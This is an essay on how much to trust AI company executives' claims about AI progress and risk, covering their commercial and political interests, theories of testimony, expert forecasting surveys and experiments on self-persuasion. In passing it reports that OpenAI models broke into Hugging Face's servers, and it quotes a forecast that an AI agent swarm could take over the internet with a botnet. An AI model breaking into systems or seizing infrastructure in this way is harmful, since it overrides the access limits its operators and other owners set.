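# How far to trust AI company executives on AI progress, AI risk and secret state programmes

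## What do AI executives make claims about, and what do they stand to gain?

A handful of companies, known as frontier companies, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their executives (founders, chief executives and other senior officers who speak for the company) often talk in public about how fast AI is improving and how much harm it could do. Philosophers call a statement testimony when the speaker offers it as true and the listener cannot fully check it. Most of what executives say about AI is testimony. Claims that a state or an army runs a secret advanced AI programme are also testimony, but even fewer people can check them.

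In September 2026 a run of such statements started a public quarrel. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, and *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) collects their replies. On 23 September Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, as Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*.

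Many people took the executives' warnings about AI as a sales pitch. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Huamani (2026) noted in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics saw the warnings as an attempt to make the products look all-powerful. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions talk of "marketing hype". President Trump called the danger to humanity a "HOAX" that served China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on what the executives had to gain. Coxon had anticipated the accusation of marketing, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt."

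The people with the most to gain from claims about AI are also the people who know most about it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that one of those models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. The company was still testing it internally, so the public could not try it. Government testers do not always get early access either. City AM cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ignoring everyone with an interest in the subject would therefore mean losing much of the available information about unreleased systems.

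### Five kinds of claim

How well a listener can check an executive's claim depends largely on its subject. Claims about present capabilities are in principle the easiest to check, because the fact already exists. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models, which four years earlier could hardly produce one coherent line of code, were now "writing most of the code at major AI companies". Customers could test a claim like this about a product on sale, but the evidence for this one is in the companies' own records. An outsider therefore has to rely on the company, its staff, or an auditor with access to the systems. The claim also depends on how the work is measured, because a model might type most of the lines while engineers still make most of the decisions.

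A forecast can be checked later if the speaker gave an event and a date. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). The date, between March and September 2027, is unusually definite, but the event is harder to check because he wrote "could" and was forecasting an ability, which a swarm might have without ever using it. If companies adopt the safeguards he wants and nothing happens, he can credit the safeguards and his critics can reply that there was never any danger. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are also hard to check, because two executives who name the same year for it may be predicting different things. ABC7 calls AGI a loosely defined term for AI that equals or exceeds people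 across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

Probabilities of catastrophe are even harder to check. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Survival is the likelier outcome at either figure, so it would not show which was right, and if humanity is destroyed, nobody will be left to check. A weather forecaster's percentages can be tested over hundreds of days, but there is no such series for human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate in physics, found 10% not unreasonable but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Samrat X and Sharma). Executives and their companies also warn of catastrophe without giving a number, and almost no outcome could refute a claim that something "could" happen. For example, Anthropic's prospectus,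 published on 26 October 2026, warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Executives also give policy advice. Over the weekend of 12 September 2026, Altman wrote that pacing AI development did not mean stopping, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be." Listeners can't check a recommendation directly against the facts, but they can check its premises (for example, that the danger is close or that researchers would make good use of the extra time) and watch what the adviser's own company does. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to one step of his three-step plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He left limits on the pace itself to agreement among companies and governments.

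Executives also make claims about rivals and governments, which they know less about than their own companies. In January 2026 Amodei described China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities", in a passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but he doesn't have the inside view of Chinese laboratories that he has of Anthropic. Similarly, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki can vouch for OpenAI, but he is a well-informed outsider to the other labs. Some claims of this kind are easy to follow up. When Amodei described the attack on Hugging Face, he linked to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which any reader can open, whereas claims about secret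 military programmes come with no such link.

### The interests at stake

A speaker has an interest in a claim if they gain or lose depending on whether listeners believe it. The obvious example is a shareholder in a company like Anthropic, who gains if investors think its technology will transform the economy. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) named it as one of three American companies that might list that year at more than a trillion dollars. In November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

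Outside shareholders have limited power over Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters but no right to any money. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Its founders can probably keep saying things that outside investors dislike for longer than most chief executives could.

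AI executives have a reason to talk up what their models can do for a business, because their companies need customers. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of the agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand. Meanwhile, buyers were having doubts. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Altman called corporate worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

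Executives also have a reason to reassure people, because a company can lose sales when its own product looks unsafe, even if it profits when AI in general looks formidable. In June 2026, during a dispute over how dangerous a flaw in an Anthropic model was, the company called the problem minor and said that rival models could produce the same results without any trick to get round their safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

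Executives also have recruitment to consider, since a few thousand specialists could work at any of these firms. Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and that reputation presumably helps it hire researchers who are worried about the technology. These researchers can also embarrass the company. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He may well have meant it, but scoffing in front of his own staff would have been risky.

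Warnings about AI can benefit a company if they lead to regulation it can live with. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. SB 53 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, so Anthropic was supporting a burden on itself, though one that small competitors escape. Amodei openly acknowledges the commercial side of slowing down, writing that if every developer does so together, they can do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro called for a mechanism by which companies and governments could jointly slow or pause development (Quartz, 2026). They published the proposal in the week of the confidential share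 filing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suspects a different benefit. She told the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside harms that exist now, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

Legal liability affects how companies word their statements. Securities law obliges a company that sells shares to tell buyers what could go wrong, and shareholders may sue a company that hides a known danger. But a frank admission may also help people harmed by the technology to sue. Mills counted almost 70,000 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, against fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing, and judged Anthropic's the most extreme in the history of such documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only brief references to existential risk and thought the company was playing down the danger to sound normal. Both descriptions fit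 a text that lawyers wrote to cover every hazard while frightening as few investors as possible, so the prospectus is weak evidence of what the executives privately expect.

The last of these interests, reputation, includes an executive's standing with politicians as well as the public. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". The company listed possible consequences, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. Trump had already announced in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company rejected terms that would have let the military use them for any lawful purpose, including mass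 domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan notes that Anthropic warned the dispute could make customers delay purchases or decide against them.

One statement can serve some of these interests and harm others. A warning of catastrophe may raise the share price by making the technology look momentous and keep anxious researchers in their jobs, but also lose the company a government contract. During an earlier quarrel with David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, Amodei issued a statement that stressed Anthropic's revenue growth and the aims it shared with the administration, but also said there were risks the company would not take for money. 404 Media read it as an attempt to calm investors. Coxon claimed that many executives tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible. That is one man's account, but wanting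 to sound sensible is an ordinary interest, and it would lead executives to say less than they believe. The objection that a statement is self-interested is therefore incomplete until the critic has named the interest and shown that it favours that particular statement.

### What an interest does to trust

Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles people to believe what others tell them. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that people trust testimony because they have found by experience that reports tend to match the facts. On this view, a listener needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker, such as a good record or corroboration from elsewhere. Philosophers now call this reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of observation and inference. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), defended the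 opposing view, now called anti-reductionism. He answered that nobody, least of all a child, could learn anything on Hume's terms. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they are told, and that they should believe a speaker until something counts against doing so.

Reductionists and anti-reductionists place the burden of proof differently, but both treat a speaker's known interest as a reason for doubt. Hume, a reductionist, listed an interest in the matter among the grounds for suspecting a witness. Most of our experience of honest reports comes from people with no reason to deceive, such as strangers giving directions, so it tells us little about someone who would make the same statement whether or not it was true. Reid's followers trust speakers by default, but they suspend that trust when the speaker has such an interest. Even sincere people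 come to believe what suits them, so a listener who learns that a speaker would profit from a belief has less reason to assume that it came from evidence. A reductionist will still want to see the executive's record before believing anything, whereas an anti-reductionist may be satisfied once something removes the suspicion, such as a sign that the statement harmed the speaker's interests more than it served them.

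It doesn't follow from either view that a claim is false because the speaker profits by making it. To infer that is to commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A speaker's interest weakens the support that their word gives to a claim, so the claim has to be judged on the other evidence. Samrat X and Sharma point out about the September warnings that the heads of the AI companies may be trying to fool the public and AI may still be a mortal danger. Similarly, Trump has an interest in calling the danger a hoax because he has tied the American economy more closely to the success of AI firms, but that doesn't show that the danger is real. The reliability of METR's findings about the attack on Hugging Face depends on METR's methods, not on who profits from citing them.

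## Do people who work for AI companies hold different views from other experts?

Surveys have found that AI company employees disagree with experts at universities and think tanks less than one might expect if working for an AI company changed what people believe about AI. Industry employees give much the same forecasts of how fast AI will improve as academics and policy researchers, although the surveys are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Experts in private firms do trust companies with AI more than academics do. The widest gap is between what a few famous executives say in public and what typical experts, inside and outside the industry, say in surveys.

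### Forecasts of AI progress

The most detailed comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. The 339 experts were 76 AI industry employees, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The researchers sorted them by current employer, so a professor who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. They put the same questions to 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

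LEAP asks for numbers, such as the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 (the median expert said 18%). Each question has rules for deciding later who was right, and panellists can win prizes for accuracy. Experts also receive up to $2,000 a year for taking part. Panellists therefore have some reason to think about their answers and give their real opinion. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

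Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups of experts two at a time, using the forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The groups differed significantly in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. A difference counted as significant if chance would produce it at most one time in twenty, so chance alone would have produced about 20 such results even if all four groups had held identical views. The researchers found no systematic difference between the groups, and they said this raised questions about the popular idea that AI company employees are unusually optimistic about fast progress.

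The result is weaker than it looks, because small groups make differences hard to detect. Across the same kinds of forecast, Murphy and colleagues found that experts as a whole expected faster progress than the public. A randomly chosen expert would give a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. With only 76 people in each group, a standard test would miss a gap of that size more than half the time. Industry employees could therefore differ from economists about as much as experts differ from the public, and many of the 408 comparisons would still show no significant difference.

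LEAP is decent evidence about the AI industry in general but weak evidence about the frontier companies. Only 20 of the 76 people in its industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the comparison pooled them with everyone else in the industry. Employees of the top AI laboratories were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who replied. The researchers gave these employees' replies extra weight, and their main conclusions did not change. But weighting can't correct for the missing replies if the employees who didn't reply think differently from those who did.

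### Forecasts of the economy

A second survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), covers similar groups in more depth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to people in the industry, counting some people twice, but only 30 completed the survey, of whom 27 met the criteria for inclusion.

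In their main results, Karger and colleagues combine the company employees and the policy researchers into one group called "AI experts". The paper's main figures therefore don't show the company employees' views separately, and a difference between AI experts and economists could come from either the employees or the policy researchers.

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of all freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all those that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. Participants divided 100% among the scenarios and then forecast the economy under each. LEAP's panel answered a shorter version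 in February 2026. That version adds a separate group of computer scientists who do not work for AI companies. The table gives each group's median answer and the range covering the middle half of answers.

| Group | Weight on rapid scenario, main survey | Weight on rapid scenario, LEAP | Yearly growth by 2050 if rapid, main survey | Yearly growth by 2050 if rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% (7–20) | 20% (10–30) | 3.5% (3.0–4.5) | 4.0% (3.1–5.6) |
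| AI experts (company employees and policy researchers) | 15% (5–20) | 23% (12–30) | 5.3% (3.1–10.0) | 6.0% (3.7–11.1) |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 15% (10–25) | not surveyed | 5.5% (3.8–10.0) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (5–15) | 15% (10–28) | 4.0% (2.6–5.0) | 3.4% (2.5–5.1) |
| Public | 19% (5–25) | 20% (15–29) | 4.5% (3.1–7.0) | 5.0% (3.5–7.8) |

AI experts put slightly more weight on rapid progress than economists do, but in the main survey the public put more weight on it than either group. AI experts and economists differ more over what rapid progress would do. In that scenario, AI experts in the same survey expected the economy to grow by 5.3% a year around 2050, against the economists' 3.5%, and expected 8% unemployment, against 6%.

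The computer scientists in LEAP forecast 5.5% growth, much closer to the AI experts' 6.0% than to the economists' 4.0%. This suggests that the difference has more to do with training than with employer. Economists have studied how slowly earlier technologies raised growth, while people who build AI tend to reason from what the systems can do. This explanation is hard to prove because the merged group includes policy researchers, but the LEAP results do show that people who don't work at AI companies can arrive at similar forecasts to the merged group.

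Forecasts also vary more within each group than between the groups. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 3.1% or less, and another quarter expected 10% or more. Those figures are nearly seven percentage points apart, while the AI experts' median and the economists' median differ by less than two. Whether a forecaster is an AI expert or an economist is therefore a poor guide to their forecast.

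Karger and colleagues also broke down the total spread in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. About 84% of it was each economist's own uncertainty, and the remaining 16% was disagreement between economists. Nearly all of that disagreement was about what the economy would do at a given speed of AI progress. Disagreement about the speed itself accounted for only 0.3% of the total spread. The pattern among AI experts was the same.

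This affects how much weight to give an executive's inside knowledge. An executive who has seen an unreleased model knows something about the speed of progress, but much less about how quickly hospitals and banks will change the way they work. On these figures, informed people disagree most about the speed of that change.

But the split depends on three coarse scenarios. Two people who both imagine the rapid one may have very different systems in mind, and the method would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Tom Cunningham, who reviewed forecasts of AI and growth in 2025, had concluded that people disagree mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues accept that the ambiguity could explain part of their result but doubt it explains much, because the written explanations suggested that most people had read the scenarios in similar ways.

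The two surveys aren't independent evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute was involved in both, several researchers worked on both, and they asked nearly the same scenario question. A flaw in the approach would probably affect both results.

### Trust in companies

Experts' views differ more clearly by employer when the question is about the companies themselves. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report Pew Research Center surveys of AI experts and American adults from summer and autumn 2024. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

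The two groups held similar views on whether the government could regulate AI effectively, so the extra confidence of experts in private firms seems to be specific to companies. If they were more trusting people in general, they would presumably have trusted the government more too. Their confidence in companies might come from loyalty, from the choice to work in one, or from seeing careful work that outsiders don't see. It isn't possible to tell from the survey which of these explanations apply.

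The private-sector experts in Pew's survey could work for any business, so the figures don't show how far employees of Anthropic or OpenAI trust their own managers. Almost two in five of these experts lacked confidence in companies. An executive who claims that people in the industry trust it to behave responsibly leaves out this large minority.

An employer may also influence its employees' trust more easily than their forecasts. LEAP's panellists know that someone will eventually score their answers, and they can lose a prize by being wrong. Nobody can score an answer about whether companies are responsible, because people disagree about what responsibility requires. This is a guess, but it would explain why employers seem to matter more in Pew's survey than in LEAP.

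These three studies compare experts' views by employer on AI's progress, its economic effects and trust in companies, but not on the chance of a catastrophe, so these comparisons neither support nor undermine Jacob Coxon's statement that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone.

### Executives against the panel

The executives' public forecasts differ from the typical expert's much more than the groups of experts differ from each other. Murphy and colleagues collected examples. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That month Sam Altman thought that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk put the chance that by 2030 AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans at about 100%. Demis Hassabis was more cautious,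 saying in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end of that range.

The panel expected slower change than Musk does. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. In August 2025, when someone wrote on X that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk replied, "Your estimates are about right."

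Murphy and colleagues originally also supported the contrast with a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. Within days of the figure's publication, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. Panellists who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and the options might have raised every panellist's idea of normal progress. One of LEAP's researchers replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. If the objection is right, the panel expected less progress than its answers suggest, and the gap with the executives is larger.

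The post's other objection led to a correction. LEAP had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario when looking back at the end of 2030, which is different from asking how probable each scenario is. The post illustrated the difference with a volcano. Suppose you think there is a 51% chance that it will erupt by 2050, and someone asks what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. Your best answer is about 100%, because an eruption is more likely than not and they would all know about it. Likewise, an expert who expects 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario might think that scenario very unlikely.

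The researcher at first defended calling the answers probabilities, arguing that forecasters can be scored against what a panel later decides. By 2 December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A writer who posts as titotal helped persuade the institute to make the change and then described the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025).

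The correction doesn't much affect the comparisons between employers, because every group answered the same question, but it means the 23% can't be used to measure how far the panel was from the executives. A later round of LEAP is more useful for that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists gave the probability that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. AGI here meant a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

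The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these answers imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, although combining medians this way is only approximate. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median year, 2047. Both years are two decades later than the dates Amodei and Altman had given.

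Experts have moved a little towards the executives' views since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked twice how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute's post gives no breakdown by employer, so it is unclear whether industry employees moved first or furthest.

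### Why the executives stand apart

Some of the gap may come from wording, because small changes to a question about AI can move the answers by decades. The post that criticised LEAP cites a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the median date for AGI shifted by 69 years depending on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations". That is three times the gap between Amodei's 2027 and the panel's 2050. LEAP's researcher replied that people can reasonably think the two words mean different things. Executives may likewise use "AGI" to mean something different from its definition in a survey.

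This explanation works better for Altman than for Amodei. Altman gave no definition in the passage that Murphy and colleagues quote, so he may have meant something easier to build than the system in LEAP's question. Amodei described AI that beats almost all humans at almost all things, which is about as demanding as LEAP's definition, so wording is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

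Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. Someone could hold both views, because Amodei was describing a possible outcome and the economists were giving the one they thought most typical.

The setting may also matter. Executives speak under their own names to investors, customers and politicians. LEAP's panellists are not named in its report, and they can win prizes for being right. A gap like this one could appear because executives exaggerate in public or because they sincerely disagree with most experts. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking executives the same questions in confidence, with the same prizes, and comparing the answers with their speeches, but none of these studies does so.

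Another possibility is that the executives do speak for their own employees, and that the surveys missed those employees. Murphy and colleagues listed 1,640 people in the industry and recruited 57 of them, or about 3%. The rate was about 8% for computer scientists and economists and 11% for policy specialists. Engineers who expect AI to transform the world in two years may well be less willing to fill in a monthly survey. If so, views at frontier companies could differ greatly from everyone else's without LEAP or Karger and colleagues detecting it. Of all the explanations, this one most weakens the claim that employers don't matter, and only a survey that reached most of the staff at one or two frontier companies could settle it.

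The simplest explanation is that these executives are unusual. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away is unlikely to found a company to build it, and Murphy and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate aggressive predictions. The four leaders they quote don't agree with one another. Musk was nearly certain about 2030, while Hassabis allowed until 2035. The panel also includes people who think as they do. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts. One panellist called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another thought the past three years of progress so immense that highly autonomous systems could follow within five. The executives would fit in at the fast end of the panel, and differ mainly in being much more famous than the people in the middle.

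That explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying, and it doesn't show that the people in the middle are right. Karger and colleagues suggest that their participants may have stayed too close to past trends because the survey prominently displayed historical data. In an earlier tournament that Murphy and colleagues describe, both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated AI progress up to 2025. The surveys do show that an executive's forecast is not the consensus view of the industry. Anyone who defends such a forecast by saying that everyone inside the companies expects the same thing needs evidence from those people, and the little that exists suggests their views vary widely.

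## How could a job change what someone says or believes?

If people at AI companies expect faster progress or worse dangers than their peers at universities, the difference could have four ordinary explanations. People who already held the view may have chosen to join (selection). Insiders may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't (information). They may say what serves their interests while believing something else (strategic speech), or they may come to believe what serves their interests (self-persuasion). A listener needs to know which explanation applies, because better information is a reason to trust insiders more, while strategic speech is a reason to trust them less.

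### Four explanations

Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, quoted in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), suggested a selection effect, in which someone who is very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to work for a company investing heavily in them. Founders are the extreme case of this effect, and *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) traces the leading companies to beliefs that came before them. DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI.

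Companies can also choose people who already share their views. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views already suit it and then leaves them alone. The scientists stay honest, but the money makes them more prominent. If selection alone explained why employees agree with their company, new recruits would arrive with the company's typical view and keep it when they left. Recruits who arrived with average views and changed their minds afterwards would be evidence against that explanation. Selection makes agreement inside a company weaker evidence for a view, because employees who agreed before they applied may have learned nothing there that bears on the question, but it doesn't make the view wrong.

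If information explains the difference, employees should disagree with outsiders mainly about things only employees can see, such as how well an unreleased model writes code, and the disagreement should shrink once the company releases the model. If outsiders study the same evidence and still disagree, something besides information contributes to the disagreement. Better knowledge can also make employees' beliefs more reliable without making their employer's statements more reliable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that in the late 1970s the oil company Exxon had compelling evidence of climate change and remarkably accurate predictions of warming, which it chose not to disclose.

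Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, prefers the strategic explanation. He told Barfield that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", and that their leaders present AI as too dangerous for anyone but themselves to handle. If this explanation is right, executives' private views differ from their public ones, and the public ones vary with the audience. It would fit poorly with an executive who gave the same forecast in confidence, or kept repeating it to people who punished them for it.

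When people persuade themselves, their public and private views match. People who take on a role that rewards a belief move towards that belief, and they still report it when their answers are confidential and they lose money for being wrong. This explanation would be wrong if their confidential answers stayed the same after they took on the role.

Surveys such as LEAP can't separate these explanations, because they compare people by employer at one point in time. Prizes for accuracy discourage strategic answers, but an optimist who joined a company, an employee who saw new evidence there and an employee who talked themselves into optimism would all give the same forecast. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, suggest comparing researchers' publications before and after they join a company. That would remove much of the selection effect,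 but it couldn't easily separate the effect of a salary from that of internal evidence, because new employees get both at about the same time.

Experiments can do better because researchers can assign roles at random and give everyone the same documents. The groups then start out alike and know the same things, so a difference between them must come from strategic speech or self-persuasion. Researchers can't randomly assign jobs at Anthropic, so the available experiments come from courts, debating tournaments and negotiation classes.

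### Experiments that assign the side

In American trials, the prosecution and the defence can each hire expert witnesses. Studies of real cases have found that these experts lean towards the side that pays them, but according to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, such studies can't explain why. Lawyers may be picking experts who already lean their way.

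Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues used a deception to get round this problem. They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop in exchange for paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) reports that 108 of these experts reviewed the same offenders' files, some believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored four offenders on two standard risk-assessment tools.

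Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution expert would rate an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of defence experts would. The effect was much bigger on the more subjective of the two scoring tools, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

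Selection and information can't explain this result, because the researchers assigned the experts to sides and gave them identical files. Strategic speech still could, since the experts were paid for their scores and some may have knowingly given the client what it wanted. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* quotes Murrie as saying that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun", but the scores alone aren't enough to tell what the experts privately believed.

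To find out what people really believe, researchers have to ask them in confidence and pay them for being right. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, did this at four international debating tournaments, where the organisers assign teams to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers collected 4,854 surveys from 473 debaters on 19 motions. Just before each debate, they asked how likely it was that certain factual claims were true. For a motion about free movement in the European Union, for example, they asked how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll had seen more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also asked how likely it was that the proposing side would win most of the parallel debates, excluding the debater's own.

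Debaters' chance of winning a cash prize was 1 − (R − p)², where p is the probability they gave that a statement was true, and R is 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who answered 70% would have a 91% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Under this rule, debaters do best on average by giving their real opinion.

Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups held the same beliefs about facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs were 7.2 percentage points apart, and each group thought the facts that helped its own side were more likely to be true. The groups were also 5.9 points apart on who would win the other debates. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. There was no clear effect on how debaters divided money between charities until after the debate.

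An hour of hearing the other side's arguments didn't clearly reduce the shift, even though debaters could list more of those arguments afterwards. At the online tournaments, most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. Schwardmann and colleagues also raised the prize for some questions from €5 to €50. This made no difference to beliefs about facts, and it reduced the gap in confidence by an amount that could be due to chance.

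The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 among more experienced ones, but both groups were equally overconfident about their side's case. The judges, who were experienced debaters, predicted the bias fairly well.

Believing your own case also seems to help you persuade others. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher. A blog post about this research, *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), describes an earlier experiment in which people took an intellectual test and then learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. Learning this made them more confident that they had done well, which the researchers measured by having them bet on their results. When the researchers raised people's confidence directly, they became more persuasive.

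Bargaining experiments suggest that being assigned a side can bias people's judgement. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a road accident and randomly assigned them to be the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a real judge had awarded based on the same papers, and were rewarded for coming close. In the 26 pairs that received no further help, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, when the judge had awarded only $30,560. About a third of these pairs failed to settle, even though delay cost both sides money.

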